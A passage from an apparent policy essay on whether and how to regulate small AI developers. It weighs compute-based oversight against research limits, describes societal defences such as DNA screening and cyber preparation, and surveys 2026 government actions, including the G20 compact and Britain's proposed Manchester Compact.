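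If dangerous AI needs enormous compute, Ball and Ramakrishnan are right to concentrate on large companies, and most of MIRI's restrictions on small projects are unnecessary. If Byrnes is right that it doesn't, MIRI is correct that only limits on research could stop a small team, but inspectors are less able to enforce those limits than any other part of its plan. Either way, the case for policing small projects closely is weaker than the case for giving groups a confidential place to take results that worry them, which would cost little. The draft agreement includes a version of this, a secure channel for reporting accidental forbidden discoveries.

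### Preparing for abilities that spread

Society can also prepare for dangerous abilities without knowing who will have them. Software companies can fix flaws faster, firms that make DNA to order can screen requests, and hospitals can prepare to keep working when their computers fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour massive investment of this kind if dangerous models become common. Such defences help against modifiers, thieves, customers and followers, and most would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

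The cost is large and ongoing, and attackers may have the advantage in some fields. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example. They add that even where defenders eventually win, there may be a dangerous period first. Good defences might contain the five people's system if it were about as capable as a skilled hacker, but probably not if it went from obscurity to superintelligence within a year or two, as Byrnes expects.

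### What governments did in 2026

Governments did very little this year to regulate small developers. The G20's *AI Prosperity Compact* (September 2026) mentions small enterprises as businesses that AI could energize. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), all the members, including China, backed favouring existing regulators over new ones for AI. In the United States, Lawfare describes an industry body, under consideration in the executive branch, whose rules would bind every frontier developer, but a five-person team would not be a member.

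Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front". There is therefore nothing yet to apply to a small developer.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could in principle go further. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on it during Britain's presidency next year, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that this comes before any dedicated British law. The outline in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, has four parts: people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check on developers, and AI must be kept from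 bad actors. None has a size limit, so read literally they would apply to a team of five people with two machines. But the outline doesn't mention small developers or explain how anyone would find them.

Britain has done more to prepare for attacks, regardless of who carries them out. Its latest budget includes £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would require providers of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. These may clarify whether "developers" in the Compact means all developers or only the large companies.
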